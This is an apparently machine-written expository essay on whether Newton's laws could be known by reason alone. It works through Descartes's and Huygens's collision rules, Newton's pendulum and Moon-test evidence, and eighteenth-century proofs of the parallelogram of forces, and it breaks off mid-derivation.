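# Whether pure reasoning could establish physical laws such as Newtonian mechanics without observation

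## What the question asks and what Newtonian mechanics contains

Newtonian mechanics is the theory of motion and gravitation that Isaac Newton published in 1687 in the *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* (*Principia*). It consists of three laws of motion and one law of gravitation, from which astronomers and engineers calculate the movements of planets, tides, projectiles and pendulums. The *Principia* is set out like a geometry book, with definitions, axioms and theorems, although Newton is usually said to have found the laws from recorded observations of the sky and timings of falling bodies. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers and mathematicians have asked whether someone could arrive at the laws by thought alone, as one arrives at Pythagoras's theorem. A milder version of the question is how few observations a reasoner would need.

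### A priori and empirical, necessary and contingent

A truth is a priori if a person can know it without relying on observation of the world, and empirical if only observation or experiment can show it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* gives the example that seven plus five equals twelve for the first kind and that it is raining outside for the second. Moser (2011) notes in *A priori* that the standard examples of a priori truths come from mathematics and those of empirical truths from natural science. Anyone who hopes to prove Newton's laws by reasoning alone therefore has to explain why they are an exception.

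Reasoning "without relying on observation" can still use concepts learned from experience. Nobody can think about red and green without having seen colours, but a person who has both concepts needs no further evidence to see that nothing is red all over and green all over at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* therefore doesn't count the experience needed merely to grasp the concepts as reliance on observation. Similarly, a person can learn from experience what a body or a push is and still reason a priori about them. A priori reasoning can also be mistaken, as when people make errors in mental arithmetic and correct them with a calculator.

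The other distinction is between necessary and contingent truths, and it does not depend on what anyone knows. A necessary truth could not have been otherwise, while a contingent truth could have been. Seven plus five could not have made thirteen, but the Earth could have had two large moons. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths are not a priori and some a priori truths are not necessary. Water is H₂O, and on his view it could not have been anything else, but chemists had to find that out. Conversely, someone who defines the metre as the length of a certain bar in Paris knows without measuring that the bar is one metre long, although the bar could have been longer or shorter.

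The example of the metre bar does little to show that physics could be done without observation. A person can know in advance how the word "metre" got its meaning, but this doesn't tell them how the bar compares in length with anything else. Most contingent truths are hard to establish by thought alone, because if several sets of laws are free of contradiction, it is hard to see how thought could single out the one that holds in the actual world. The most direct way to deduce Newton's laws without observation would be to show that no other laws were possible.

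### Inventing, ranking and establishing a law

People who disagree about what reasoning can do are often talking about different achievements. In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell divided discovery into having a "happy thought", developing it and using it to bind the known facts together, and verifying it. Twentieth-century philosophers distinguished only the context of discovery, in which someone conceives an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists test it. Karl Popper held that only testing is open to logical analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. For this question, it helps to divide justification further into ranking a law above its rivals and establishing it.

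Inventing a law means writing it down as a possibility. A mathematician can do this for many force laws, and Newton did something similar in the first book of the *Principia*, where he worked out how bodies would move under forces that grow with distance, forces that shrink as its square or cube, and forces that vary with distance in any way at all. But even inventing laws may depend on observation. A reasoner without the concept of mass, for example, cannot write down a law about masses. In *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, the computer scientist Davis (2018) finds it unrealistic to suppose that a complete set of theories is available before any data arrive, because scientists' earlier observations shape the language in which they frame their next theory.

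Ranking hypotheses requires a reason to prefer one to another. Suppose that under one hypothesis gravity falls off as the distance to the power 2, and under another as the distance to the power 2.0000001. Before any measurement, a reasoner might prefer the first because it is simpler. Rough measurements would fit both hypotheses, so they would not change that preference. Similarly, a law's ability to explain the facts is seldom decisive, because several other laws usually explain them too.

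Establishing a law means showing that it holds in the actual world. Newton's laws hold only approximately, though very accurately for bodies that are neither extremely fast nor in extremely strong gravity. Pure reason could not prove that they hold exactly and everywhere, because that claim is false. One could reasonably hope to establish only that they hold very nearly over some range of circumstances, and it is not obvious how a reasoner without data would find the limits of that range.

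### The components of Newtonian mechanics

Newton's own statements of his laws differ from those in a modern textbook. The formula F = ma appears in no edition of the *Principia*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* notes. Newton wrote that a change in motion is proportional to the impressed force and is along the line of that force. He measured the change by the distance between where the body would have been after a given time without the force and where it actually is. Jacob Hermann printed the law in its modern form in 1716. The table uses modern notation, in which F, a, v and the position x have both size and direction, except that in the row for the inverse-square law F is only the size of the force.

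| Component | Formula | In words | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus and the description of motion | v = dx/dt, a = dv/dt | Velocity is the rate of change of position; acceleration is the rate of change of velocity | Mathematics |
| Inertia (first law) | If F = 0, v is constant | A body free of forces stays at rest or moves in a straight line at constant speed | Claim about the world |
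| Second law | F = ma | Force equals mass times acceleration | Claim about the world, once force and mass have measures of their own |
| Action and reaction (third law) | F₁₂ = −F₂₁ | If one body pushes or pulls another, the second pushes or pulls the first equally hard in the opposite direction | Claim about the world |
| Addition of forces | F = F₁ + F₂ + … | Several forces on a body act like the single force found by laying their arrows tip to tail | Claim about the world; the sum of arrows is mathematics |
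| Inverse-square law | F = Gm₁m₂/r² | Two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses, and a quarter as strongly at twice the distance | Claim about the world |
| Constants, masses, starting positions and velocities | G ≈ 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ N·m²/kg²; m, x(0) and v(0) for each body | How strong gravity is, how much matter there is, and where it was and how it was moving at the start | Particular facts, known by measurement |

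Only the first row is pure mathematics, and applying even that row to real bodies requires assumptions. Newton assumed that distances obey three-dimensional Euclidean geometry and that whether two distant events happen at the same time does not depend on the observer, and both assumptions later proved wrong.

The older view that a body moves only as long as something pushes it is as free of contradiction as inertia, though inertia looks self-evident to people who learned it at school. One can write the older view as F = kv, with force proportional to velocity, and solve the resulting equations with the same calculus. Everyday experience seems to favour this view, since a cart stops when the horse stops pulling it.

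Two facts count against treating F = ma as a definition of force, as some readers do, which would make it a priori but empty. First, the force in Newton's laws is the same quantity that already figured in the theory of levers and balances, so one can measure it on a body at rest. Second, mass can also be measured independently. Newton defined it in *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* as the product of density and volume, and his contemporaries could find densities by comparing substances with water. An experimenter who measured force and mass separately could therefore discover that F = ma fails.

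The third law can also be stated as the conservation of momentum, which will matter for later attempts to prove it. If two bodies act only on each other, then m₁a₁ = −m₂a₂, so m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ = 0, and the total momentum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, never changes. Newton also knew a third version, in which the bodies' common centre of gravity stays at rest or in uniform motion however they act on one another. Given the second law, a proof of any one of the three would also prove the others.

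The addition of forces is easy to overlook as a physical claim because it sounds like arithmetic. But two quarts of water and two quarts of carbon tetrachloride do not make four quarts of liquid, even though two plus two is four. Similarly, the geometry of vectors is a priori, but it is a physical claim that the pulls of the Sun and Jupiter on Saturn add as vectors, with neither altering the other. Davis remarks that the equations people print on T-shirts leave this out. In the full equation, each particle's mass times its acceleration equals the vector sum of its attractions toward every other particle.

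The inverse-square law shows most clearly what mathematics and observation each contribute to Newtonian mechanics. A body that circles at radius r with period T moves at speed v = 2πr/T, and its acceleration toward the centre is v²/r, or 4π²r/T². If the periods of several planets grow as some power n of their distances, so that T is proportional to rⁿ, the acceleration varies as 1/r²ⁿ⁻¹. This derivation requires no observation, but mathematics alone does not determine n. If all planets had the same period (n = 0), the attraction would increase with distance; if periods grew in proportion to distance (n = 1), it would fall off as 1/r. Johannes Kepler had found from astronomical records that n is 3/2, which gives 1/r².

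Newton described this procedure himself. In mathematics, we investigate the forces that follow from any conditions we suppose, and then, "coming down to physics", we compare them with the phenomena. Brading, in *Newton’s Principia and philosophical mechanics*, interprets the whole work this way, with a strict boundary between the rational mechanics of Books 1 and 2 and the physics of Book 3. Rational mechanics is the science of motion built as a deductive system from a few principles, on the model of geometry. On Brading's reading, the laws of motion belong to both rational mechanics and physics, so their place at the start of a deductive system does not show that they are a priori.

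The last row of the table contains far more numbers than the laws do. A model that treats the Sun and its eight planets as points needs nine masses, plus three position coordinates and three velocity components for each body, for a total of 63 numbers besides G. Nobody claims to deduce these 63 numbers, and without them the laws cannot predict where Mars will be tonight.

The list is also incomplete for bodies with size and shape, so someone who deduced Newton's three laws from reason would still have mechanics only for point masses. For example, when two weights fixed at different heights on a rigid rod swing together, the three laws give the motion of each weight only if the force the rod transmits between them is already known, and the laws do not supply that force. Stan's *From metaphysical principles to dynamical laws* recounts that Leonhard Euler eventually added a second law to F =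 ma, which states that the turning effect of the forces on a system equals the rate of change of its angular momentum.

### Observation and experiment

Observing means recording what happens anyway, while experimenting means arranging conditions so that the outcome depends on the quantity one wants to know. The distinction matters here because the main source for the theory of gravitation was planetary records, some of them going back to Babylonian astronomy, and nobody in Newton's day could experiment on a planet. Someone who could not do experiments could still use all of these records, but someone who could not use observation at all would not know that there were planets.

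Each kind of observation bears on only part of the theory, and Davis gives several examples. Timing how long an object takes to fall various distances gives indirect information about its acceleration, but none about forces, masses or the distance to the centre of the Earth. Holding a stone gives a fairly direct but very imprecise impression of its weight, though the holder actually feels the stone pressing on the hand. Astronomers on a moving Earth recorded only the directions in which planets appeared, and these did not give absolute distances.

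Planetary orbits also leave G undetermined, however accurately astronomers record them. For a planet of mass m moving at speed v in a circle of radius r, the force needed to keep it on the circle equals the Sun's attraction, so mv²/r = GMm/r². The planet's mass cancels, leaving v²r = GM. Astronomers can therefore use speeds and distances to find the product of G and the Sun's mass M, but not either factor alone.

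Henry Cavendish separated the two factors by experiment in 1798. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a wire, placed heavy balls near the small ones, and measured how far the rod turned. The small balls weighed 1.61 pounds each, and the force on them was less than two ten-millionths of a newton. To infer this force, he first let the rod swing freely and calculated the wire's stiffness from the period, about 20 minutes. This was the first arrangement that let someone directly measure both the attracting masses and the distance between them. It also relied on much physics besides gravitation. The wire had to resist twisting in proportion to the angle, and the balls' masses had to stay the same when they were moved from the scales to the apparatus. Davis concludes that the law of gravity is a small part of what one must know to interpret the result.

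### The three positions

There are three positions on how much observation a reasoner would need to know these laws. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has recently defended the view that it takes a great deal, including experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has argued since 2008 that a little observation is enough for a sufficiently powerful reasoner. The oldest position is that the basic laws need no observation at all. René Descartes held this view four decades before the *Principia* and based his laws of motion on the nature of God's action.

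## Laws of motion deduced from reason, and what Newton took from observation, 1638–1687

### Galileo's tied stones

In 1638, six years before Descartes published his laws, Galileo Galilei published a dialogue attacking Aristotle's rule that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. In the English text, the University of Virginia's *Two New Sciences*, one speaker, Sagredo, says he has tested this and claims that a cannonball dropped from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres) lands less than a span ahead of a musket ball. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies that a short argument can refute Aristotle even without an experiment.

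Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4. If someone ties them together, the small stone should slow the large one and the large stone should speed up the small one, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall faster than 8, which contradicts the first result. The argument doesn't depend on strict proportion, so it counts equally against any rule on which speed increases with weight.

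Two equal stones falling side by side have the same speed, so tying them together changes nothing, and a stone of twice the weight should fall no faster than either. The same reasoning applies to any number of equal stones, so any two stones of one material should fall at the same speed if their weights are whole multiples of some small common weight.

The tied-stones argument assumes that tied stones fall like one stone of their combined weight, and Galileo knew of cases where that is false. Stones sink through two cubits of water in a pulse-beat, while the finest sand takes many hours. Galileo explained that small bodies have more surface for their weight. Sawing a two-inch cube into eight one-inch cubes keeps the total weight the same but doubles the total surface, from 24 square inches to 48, so the water slows the pieces more. Someone who knew the argument but had no experience of water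 or air would not know when to distrust it.

The argument does not settle whether lead and cork fall alike, even in a vacuum. Suppose lead falls with a speed of 8 and cork with a speed of 4, whatever their weights. A lead ball tied to a cork ball might then fall at 6 without contradiction, because the pair is part lead and part cork. In modern terms, let q measure how strongly gravity pulls on a body, let m be the body's mass, and let the ratio q/m depend on the material. The body's acceleration is proportional to q/m. For a tied pair it is proportional to (q₁ + q₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which always lies between the two separate ratios. Electric forces work this way, with charge in place of q, so it is a contingent fact that gravity does not.

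Galileo limited his conclusion to bodies of the same specific gravity, and for different materials he turned to observation. In mercury, gold sinks while lead floats. In air, a gold ball falling 100 cubits would land less than four finger-breadths ahead of a copper one. Since the differences shrink as the medium gets thinner, he judged it "highly probable" that all bodies would fall equally fast in a vacuum. He also hung a lead ball and a cork ball, the lead more than a hundred times as heavy, from equal threads four or five cubits long. The cork's swings died away sooner, but he reported that the two balls kept time with each other for a hundred swings and even a thousand.

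### Descartes's laws and his collision rules

Galileo had used reasoning to reject one rule. Descartes, in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), hoped to derive all of physics from principles as evident as those of geometry. He started from the premise that God never changes, either in himself or in how he acts, and concluded that God has preserved the quantity of motion he gave matter at the creation. Descartes measured this quantity as size times speed, so a body twice as large as another and half as fast has the same amount of motion.

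He drew three laws from this. First, a thing left to itself stays in the state it is in, so a moving body goes on moving. Second, a moving body tends to move in a straight line, because God preserves the motion it has at each instant, regardless of any curve it followed before. Third, a body that meets a stronger one turns aside and keeps all its motion, while a body that meets a weaker one carries it along and loses as much motion as it gives.

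Descartes's first two laws of motion look like a success for pure reason, since together they come close to Newton's law of inertia. One difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics*, is that Descartes took rest and uniform motion to be contrary states, whereas later mechanics treats them as the same state. Descartes did mention that a stone released from a sling flies off in a straight line, but *Descartes' Physics* says his evidence for the laws was not empirical.

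Descartes's derivation is weak because God's constancy doesn't determine what God keeps constant. An unchanging God could preserve a body's place as easily as its velocity, and bodies left alone would then stop. He could also preserve the total of size times speed, of size times velocity (which counts motion to the left as negative), or of size times the square of the speed. Descartes chose size times speed, which is not in fact conserved.

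The mistake shows in Descartes's seven rules for collisions between perfectly hard bodies. Under rule four, a smaller body that strikes a larger one at rest bounces back at its original speed and leaves the larger one unmoved, however fast it arrives. Descartes reasoned that a resting body resists a fast blow more than a slow one, so the larger body always has the greater force. In a real elastic collision, where no kinetic energy is lost, a body of mass 1 and speed 1 that strikes a resting body of mass 2 bounces back at speed 1/3, and the larger body moves forward at speed 2/3. (Mass here stands in for what Descartes called size.)

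Under rule five, a larger body that strikes a smaller one at rest carries it along, sharing its motion so that both end with equal speeds. The change from rule four to rule five is abrupt enough to seem suspicious even without measurement. If a body of mass 1 and speed 1 strikes a resting body of mass 1.001, it bounces back at full speed, but if the resting body has mass 0.999, both move forward at about half speed.

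The two rules also conflict more directly. To an observer moving along with the small body in the first example, the small body is at rest and the body of mass 2 approaches at speed 1, so rule five applies. The large body's quantity of motion, 2, is shared over a total mass of 3, and both bodies move off at 2/3 in the large one's original direction. Adding the observer's own velocity gives their velocity relative to the ground, −2/3 + 1 = 1/3. Both bodies should therefore move forward at 1/3, but under rule four the small one bounces back at 1 and the large one stays at rest. Lecture slides from UC Davis also contrast these two rules by changing which body counts as moving.

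| | Velocity of mass 1 | Velocity of mass 2 | Total mass × speed | Total mass × velocity | Total mass × speed² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After, by rule four | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After, by rule five, translated back | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| After an elastic collision | −1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 1 | 1 |

Descartes could avoid the contradiction by holding that rest and motion are really different, and so denying that the same rules hold for both observers. But this was awkward for him, because he also wrote that when two touching bodies separate, there is as much motion in one as in the other, which makes it hard to say which is really at rest.

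Descartes admitted that experience often seems to conflict with his rules. He explained that they apply to perfectly hard bodies isolated from everything else, and that no such bodies exist in our part of the universe. This defence may be fair for an idealised law, but it meant that no collision anyone could stage would count against the rules. He also had no independent way to work out how much the air or the softness of the bodies changed the result.

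### Huygens's boat

Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician whose father knew Descartes, found the correct rules for elastic collisions. Van Holten (2025) recounts in *On Huygens’ derivation of the laws of elastic collisions* that Huygens had most of the results in his notes by 1652 and published a summary in 1669. The full treatise appeared only in 1703, after his death. Whewell also credits Christopher Wren and John Wallis with correct laws, which they sent to the Royal Society at about the same time as Huygens sent his.

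Huygens began with three assumptions. A body that meets no obstacle keeps moving at constant speed in a straight line. Two equal hard bodies that collide head-on at equal speeds rebound at the same speed. Collisions follow the same rules for all observers in uniform motion, which is the principle of relativity.

In a version of the proof printed in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII. Correspondance 1670-1675*, Huygens imagines a man in a boat that glides along a riverbank. The man holds two equal balls on strings and swings them together, each at speed 1 relative to the boat, so they bounce back at speed 1. Suppose the boat moves to the right at speed 1. To someone on the bank, the ball that swings to the left is at rest before the collision and the other approaches it at speed 2. Afterwards the first ball moves off at speed 2 and the second stands still. Huygens has found what happens when a moving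 ball strikes an equal one at rest, using only the symmetrical case and the boat's motion. By changing the speed of the boat, he could show that equal balls always exchange velocities.

Huygens needed more assumptions for unequal bodies. He assumed that if one body reverses direction in a collision and keeps its speed, the other does too. If a body at rest moves off at speed u after being struck, an observer on a boat moving the same way at u/2 sees it approach at u/2 and leave at u/2 in the opposite direction. By Huygens's assumption, the observer must also see the other body reverse direction and keep its speed, so the velocity of each body relative to the other reverses. Someone on the bank sees the same reversal, because the boat's motion adds the same amount to every velocity. With v for velocities before the collision and v′ for velocities after it, v₂′ − v₁′ = −(v₂ − v₁).

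Huygens then imagined that the bodies had gained their speeds by falling and that, after colliding, they turned upward and rose as high as their new speeds would carry them. By Galileo's law of fall, the height is proportional to the square of the speed. Evangelista Torricelli had held that the common centre of gravity of a set of bodies cannot rise by itself, and Huygens extended this to colliding bodies. Since the collision could also run in reverse, the centre of gravity must return to exactly its old height. It follows that

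m₁v₁² + m₂v₂² = m₁v₁′² + m₂v₂′².

For the masses 1 and 2, these two equations give 3v₁′² + 4v₁′ + 1 = 0. The solutions are v₁′ = −1/3, which is the elastic result, and v₁′ = −1, which leaves the large body at rest and is Descartes's rule four. So rule four passes both tests for an observer on the bank. But it fails for an observer who keeps moving at the small body's initial velocity, for whom the total of mass times speed squared would rise from 2 to 6. The elastic result keeps that total at 2.

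If this total is to stay constant for every boat, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ must stay constant too, because changing boats alters the total by an amount that depends on m₁v₁ + m₂v₂. This is the conservation of momentum. Van Holten reaches it by dividing by v₁ + v₁′, which fails when that sum is zero, as in rule four. The proof therefore relies heavily on the principle of relativity.

The origin of the relativity principle itself is less clear. Huygens listed it among his hypotheses. In DBNL's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VI. Correspondance 1666-1669*, he assumes that bodies rebound in the same way relative to him whether he moves them himself or someone else gives them the same motions relative to him. According to a Tufts University lecture, this assumption and two principles Descartes accepted together refute Descartes's third and sixth rules, but a follower of Descartes might reject relativity.

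The older law F = kv, on which bodies move only while something pushes them, involves no contradiction. If it were true, a ball left alone on a moving boat would come to rest relative to the bank. A passenger would see it drift toward the stern and could tell that the boat was moving. People who had travelled on smooth water knew that this doesn't happen.

The principle is hard to derive from the idea that motion is only a relation between bodies. That idea would seem to make all motions equivalent, including jerks and rotations, yet anyone standing in a boat can feel it lurch. Huygens limited the principle to uniform motion. In *Huygens on Inertial Structure and Relativity*, Stan defends Huygens's concept of relative motion as a foundation strong enough to support most of the law of inertia and to explain rotation, though with some tension.

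Huygens's other assumptions also go beyond logic. He assumed that two equal hard bodies meeting at equal speeds bounce back at full speed. Symmetry requires only that they behave alike, which they would also do if both stopped, as two lumps of clay do. He also assumed Galileo's law of fall, which came from experiment, and Torricelli's principle, which came from long experience with weights and machines.

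Huygens also took agreement with experiment more seriously than Descartes had. In a Latin draft reproduced by DBNL, a digital library of Dutch literature, he replied to people who defended Descartes's rules by blaming imperfect materials. He wrote that if his own proofs were false, it would be strange for the errors always to cancel out so that bodies behaved as he predicted.

### What the *Principia* took from observation

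Newton accepted the results of Wren, Wallis and Huygens, but he stated the laws of motion as axioms and then described some of the evidence for them, offering no proof from God or from symmetry. He derived the principle of relativity, which Huygens had assumed, as a corollary of the laws.

Newton's evidence for the first law is thin. He mentioned projectiles, a spinning top, and the planets and comets. Pulte, in *Order of Nature and Orders of Science*, points out that none of these shows a body moving uniformly in a straight line. Projectiles slow down and fall, and planets travel in curves. They are examples of inertia only if one has already separated the effects of air and gravity from the motion the body would otherwise have.

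Newton tested the third law by experiment. He hung balls from ten-foot cords and let them collide after swinging through arcs of 8, 12 or 16 feet. To correct for air resistance, he first measured how much of its arc a ball lost when it swung freely. He found that each ball gained as much motion as the other lost, with errors of less than three inches in the arcs. In one example, a ball arrives with 9 parts of motion and continues with 2, while the ball it struck moves off with 7. The result held for soft bodies as well as hard ones. Balls of tightly wound wool separated at about 5/9 of the speed at which they had met, and glass balls at about 15/16. Huygens's proof covers only bodies that rebound without loss, so these trials supported the third law where that proof did not apply.

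Newton extended the third law to attraction by argument. If two bodies attracted each other with an obstacle holding them apart, and one pulled harder than the other, they would press unequally on the obstacle. All three would then accelerate together with nothing outside pushing them, which would violate the first law. He then tested this by floating a lodestone and a piece of iron in separate vessels that touched each other on still water, and neither drove the other along.

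Newton also tested a question that Galileo's argument about tied stones had not settled. He hung two equal wooden boxes from threads eleven feet long, so that they met the same air resistance. He filled one with wood and put an equal weight of gold in the other, then repeated the trial with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. The boxes swung in time with each other. Newton judged that he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand in the ratio of weight to mass, which would leave two pendulums swinging in opposite directions after a thousand swings.

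For gravitation, Newton relied on astronomers' records. The table uses the planets' periods and Kepler's figures for their mean distances from the Sun, both as printed in later editions of the *Principia*. If periods grow as the 3/2 power of distance, the last two columns should match, and they do to within half a percent.

| Planet | Distance (Earth = 1) | Distance to the power 3/2 | Period in years |
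|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.616 | 0.615 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.880 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.197 | 11.85 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.33 | 29.46 |

The orbital periods of Jupiter's moons also vary as the 3/2 power of their distances from the planet. The outermost of the four moons that Galileo discovered takes 9.4 times as long to orbit as the innermost and is about 4.5 times as far from Jupiter. Given the laws of motion, this relation implies that the force on the moons varies as the inverse square of their distance from Jupiter.

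The orbits provide a finer test. Newton proved that if the force differs slightly from an inverse square, an oval orbit slowly turns, so that the planet's farthest point from the Sun moves round the sky. With an exponent of 2.01 instead of 2, that point would advance by about 1.8 degrees in each revolution. For Mars, which orbits the Sun about 53 times in a century, the advance would add up to more than 90 degrees, but astronomers saw nothing like that.

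### The Moon test

These records show that a force pulls the planets toward the Sun and Jupiter's moons toward Jupiter, but not that the same force makes a stone fall. To connect the two, Newton compared the Moon's motion with that of falling bodies on Earth.

The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre and orbits in 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes. French measurements gave the Earth a circumference of 123,249,600 Paris feet (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres). The Moon's orbit is 60 times as long, so the Moon travels about 188,000 feet a minute. If nothing pulled on the Moon, it would move in a straight line. In a minute it falls below that line by very nearly the square of 188,000 divided by the diameter of the orbit, or 15.0 feet. A small allowance for the Sun's pull, which Newton explained in later editions, raises this to 15 1/12 feet.

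If the force weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as strong at the Earth's surface as at the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away. A body at the surface should then fall 3,600 times as far in a minute as the Moon's 15 1/12 feet. The distance a body falls grows as the square of the time, and a second is a sixtieth of a minute, so the body should fall 15 1/12 feet in a second. Huygens had worked out the actual distance from the length of a pendulum that beat seconds in Paris. It was 15 feet, 1 inch and 1 7/9 lines, a line being a twelfth of an inch. The two figures agree to within a tenth of a percent.

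The agreement is somewhat closer than the data justified. The predicted fall depends on the cube of the Moon's distance in Earth radii, and most of the estimates Newton cited lay between 59 and 60½. At 59 the prediction is about 5 percent too low, and at 60½ about 2½ percent too high. Still, the test easily distinguishes between force laws. The same calculation would predict a fall of about 3 inches in the first second if the force fell off as 1/r, and about 900 feet if it fell off as 1/r³.

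Apart from geometry and the laws of motion, the calculation uses only measurements. If Newton's figure for the Earth's size had been 15 percent too small, the same reasoning would have given less than 13 feet, and he would have had to conclude that gravity doesn't hold the Moon in its orbit, or at least not by itself.

Even the successful comparison doesn't logically prove that gravity and the force on the Moon are the same. Newton appealed to a rule to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. He added that if the two forces were different, both would act on a stone near the ground, and it would fall twice as far as it does, about 30 feet in the first second.

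### Deduced from phenomena, or treated as axioms

Newton claimed that his principles were "deduced from Phaenomena & made general by Induction". This describes his argument for gravitation reasonably well. The phenomena are the periods and shapes of the orbits. Given the laws of motion, one can calculate the force from these, and induction then extends the result from the planets and moons to all bodies. Newton thus deduced forces from observed motions, whereas Descartes started from God and deduced the motions. But the laws of motion can't be deduced in the same way, because every such deduction already uses them.

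In 1713 Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, questioned Newton's use of the third law to infer that the planets attract the Sun. Observing their orbits shows only that they accelerate toward it. Cotes gave the example of two globes on a table, one at rest and the other pushed toward it by an invisible hand. A bystander would see the moving globe tend toward the resting one, just as a planet tends toward the Sun, but could not conclude that the moving globe pulled on the resting one. Cotes wrote that until someone answered this objection, he could not reply to a critic who accused Newton of inventing a hypothesis. Newton answered that the laws of motion were as certain in experimental philosophy as axioms are in geometry.

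Pulte (2012), in *Rational Mechanics in the Eighteenth Century*, emphasises this reply. He notes that Newton called his laws "axiomata sive leges motus", axioms or laws of motion, and argues that a law of nature has to explain what bodies do, while an axiom has to organise a theory. Newton's stated method was that if experiments found an exception to a general conclusion, the conclusion should be limited to the cases where it holds, but he did not apply this to the laws of motion. He wrote of a possible counterexample to them that "there is no such phaenomenon in all nature". Pulte argues that when a prediction failed, Newton would revise the particular force he had supposed and keep the axioms, whose certainty, on this reading, came from mathematics rather than the evidence.

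Pulte is right that Newton was more confident than his experiments allowed. Pendulum trials with errors of up to three inches in the swing cannot establish an exact law for every body in the universe. The first two laws are also hard to test by themselves, because one can explain almost any unexpected acceleration by supposing an unknown force. But the evidence still mattered, because if the colliding balls had gained and lost unequal amounts of motion, or the lodestone had pushed the iron across the water, Newton would have had no third law to defend against Cotes. Newton refused to consider exceptions after trials that could have contradicted the law, whereas Descartes had arranged no such trials for his rules.

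Newton may also have found exceptions hard to imagine because of how he thought about bodies. Stan describes an early, speculative account in which Newton supposed that God makes bodies by giving certain regions of space the power to resist penetration, to affect our senses, and to move according to the laws of motion. On this account, obeying the laws is part of being a body, so one can know without experiment that all bodies obey them, but only experience can show that stones and planets are bodies in this sense.

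## Attempts to prove the laws of motion, 1726–1788

Newton called his laws of motion axioms and left them without proof. Over the next century, several of Europe's leading mathematicians working in rational mechanics tried to prove them. According to Pulte, they modelled this science on Euclid's geometry and required its first principles to be certain, so that no observation could overturn them. The principles could come from reason, as Descartes held, or from phenomena, as Newton held, but only one set could be true.

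That last requirement caused difficulty because the followers of Descartes, Newton and Leibniz each had their own axioms. By the middle of the century, mathematicians were also using the conservation of momentum, the conservation of "live force" (mass times the square of the speed), the principle of least action and several other principles, often because each had solved some class of problems. To make mechanics resemble geometry, someone had to show which of these followed from which. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, who published a critical history of mechanics in 1883, called the resulting attempts at proof a "mania of demonstration".

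### Bernoulli and Euler on the second law

In 1726 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that some laws of mechanics are necessary and others are not. He thought the rule for adding forces, the parallelogram of forces, was a truth of geometry. If two arrows drawn from a point represent two forces, the diagonal from that point of the parallelogram they form represents the single force with the same effect.

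According to Lange (2009), in *A Tale of Two Vectors*, Bernoulli suggested that force might have been proportional to the square, square root or cube root of acceleration, and that forces would still have combined by the parallelogram rule. Newton derived the rule from the second law by dividing forces F and G on a mass m by m to get the accelerations F/m and G/m, adding these as vectors, and multiplying the sum by m to get the combined force. Bernoulli couldn't accept this derivation because he thought the rule was necessary, and a law that could have been different cannot explain a necessary rule.

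Leonhard Euler replied in his *Mechanica* (1736) that the second law was necessarily true and that Bernoulli's alternatives involved a contradiction. To derive one, suppose that a force of 1 gives a body an acceleration of 1, and that force grows as the square of acceleration, so that a force of 2 gives an acceleration of about 1.41. Two forces of 1 in the same direction make a force of 2. But if each force accelerates the body as if the other were absent, the body accelerates at 2. The two results agree only if acceleration is proportional to force.

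Lange points out that Bernoulli could avoid the contradiction by applying the alternative law only to the combined force and not to each force separately, so that the body accelerates at 1.41. The argument for necessity therefore depends on bodies responding to each force independently, which is a claim about the world. Even with that claim, the argument shows only that the effect of a force is proportional to the force. Someone who believed the older law F = kv could make the same argument with velocity in place of acceleration.

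The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert took neither side. He thought the existing proofs of the second law were open to objection, and he found their underlying axiom, that effects are proportional to their causes, vague and obscure. He used "accelerating force" only as a name for the rate at which a body's velocity changes. This made the law certain by turning it into a definition, but the definition alone cannot be used to predict how a spring or a magnet will move a body.

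### A proof of the parallelogram of forces

Bernoulli's proof that forces add by the parallelogram rule was long, and others looked for shorter ones. One approach reduces the problem to an equation for one unknown function. It goes back to d'Alembert and to Daviet de Foncenex, who published it in Turin in the early 1760s. In 1811, Siméon Denis Poisson gave it the form that became standard.

Suppose two forces of size 1 pull on a point, one at an angle θ to the left of a central line and the other at θ to the right. Let f(θ) be the size of their resultant, the single force equivalent to the two together.

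1. The arrangement is the same on the left and the right, so the resultant lies along the central line. If the forces have size P instead of 1, the resultant is P times f(θ).
2. Replace each of the two forces by a pair of equal forces, at an angle φ on either side of it. For each pair to have a resultant of 1, its two members must have size Q = 1/f(φ).
3. There are now four forces of size Q. The outer two lie at θ + φ from the central line and have the resultant Q f(θ + φ). The inner two lie at θ − φ and have the resultant Q f(θ − φ). Both resultants lie along the central line, so they add like ordinary numbers.
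4. The sum must equal the original resultant, f(θ). Multiplying through by f(φ) gives f(θ)f(φ) = f(θ + φ) + f(θ − φ).
5. Two forces in the same direction add up to 2, so f(0) = 2. Two opposite forces cancel, so f(90°) = 0. Setting φ = θ in the equation gives f(θ)² = f(2θ) + 2, and for θ = 45° this yields f = √2, as Pythagoras's theorem would for two arrows at right angles.
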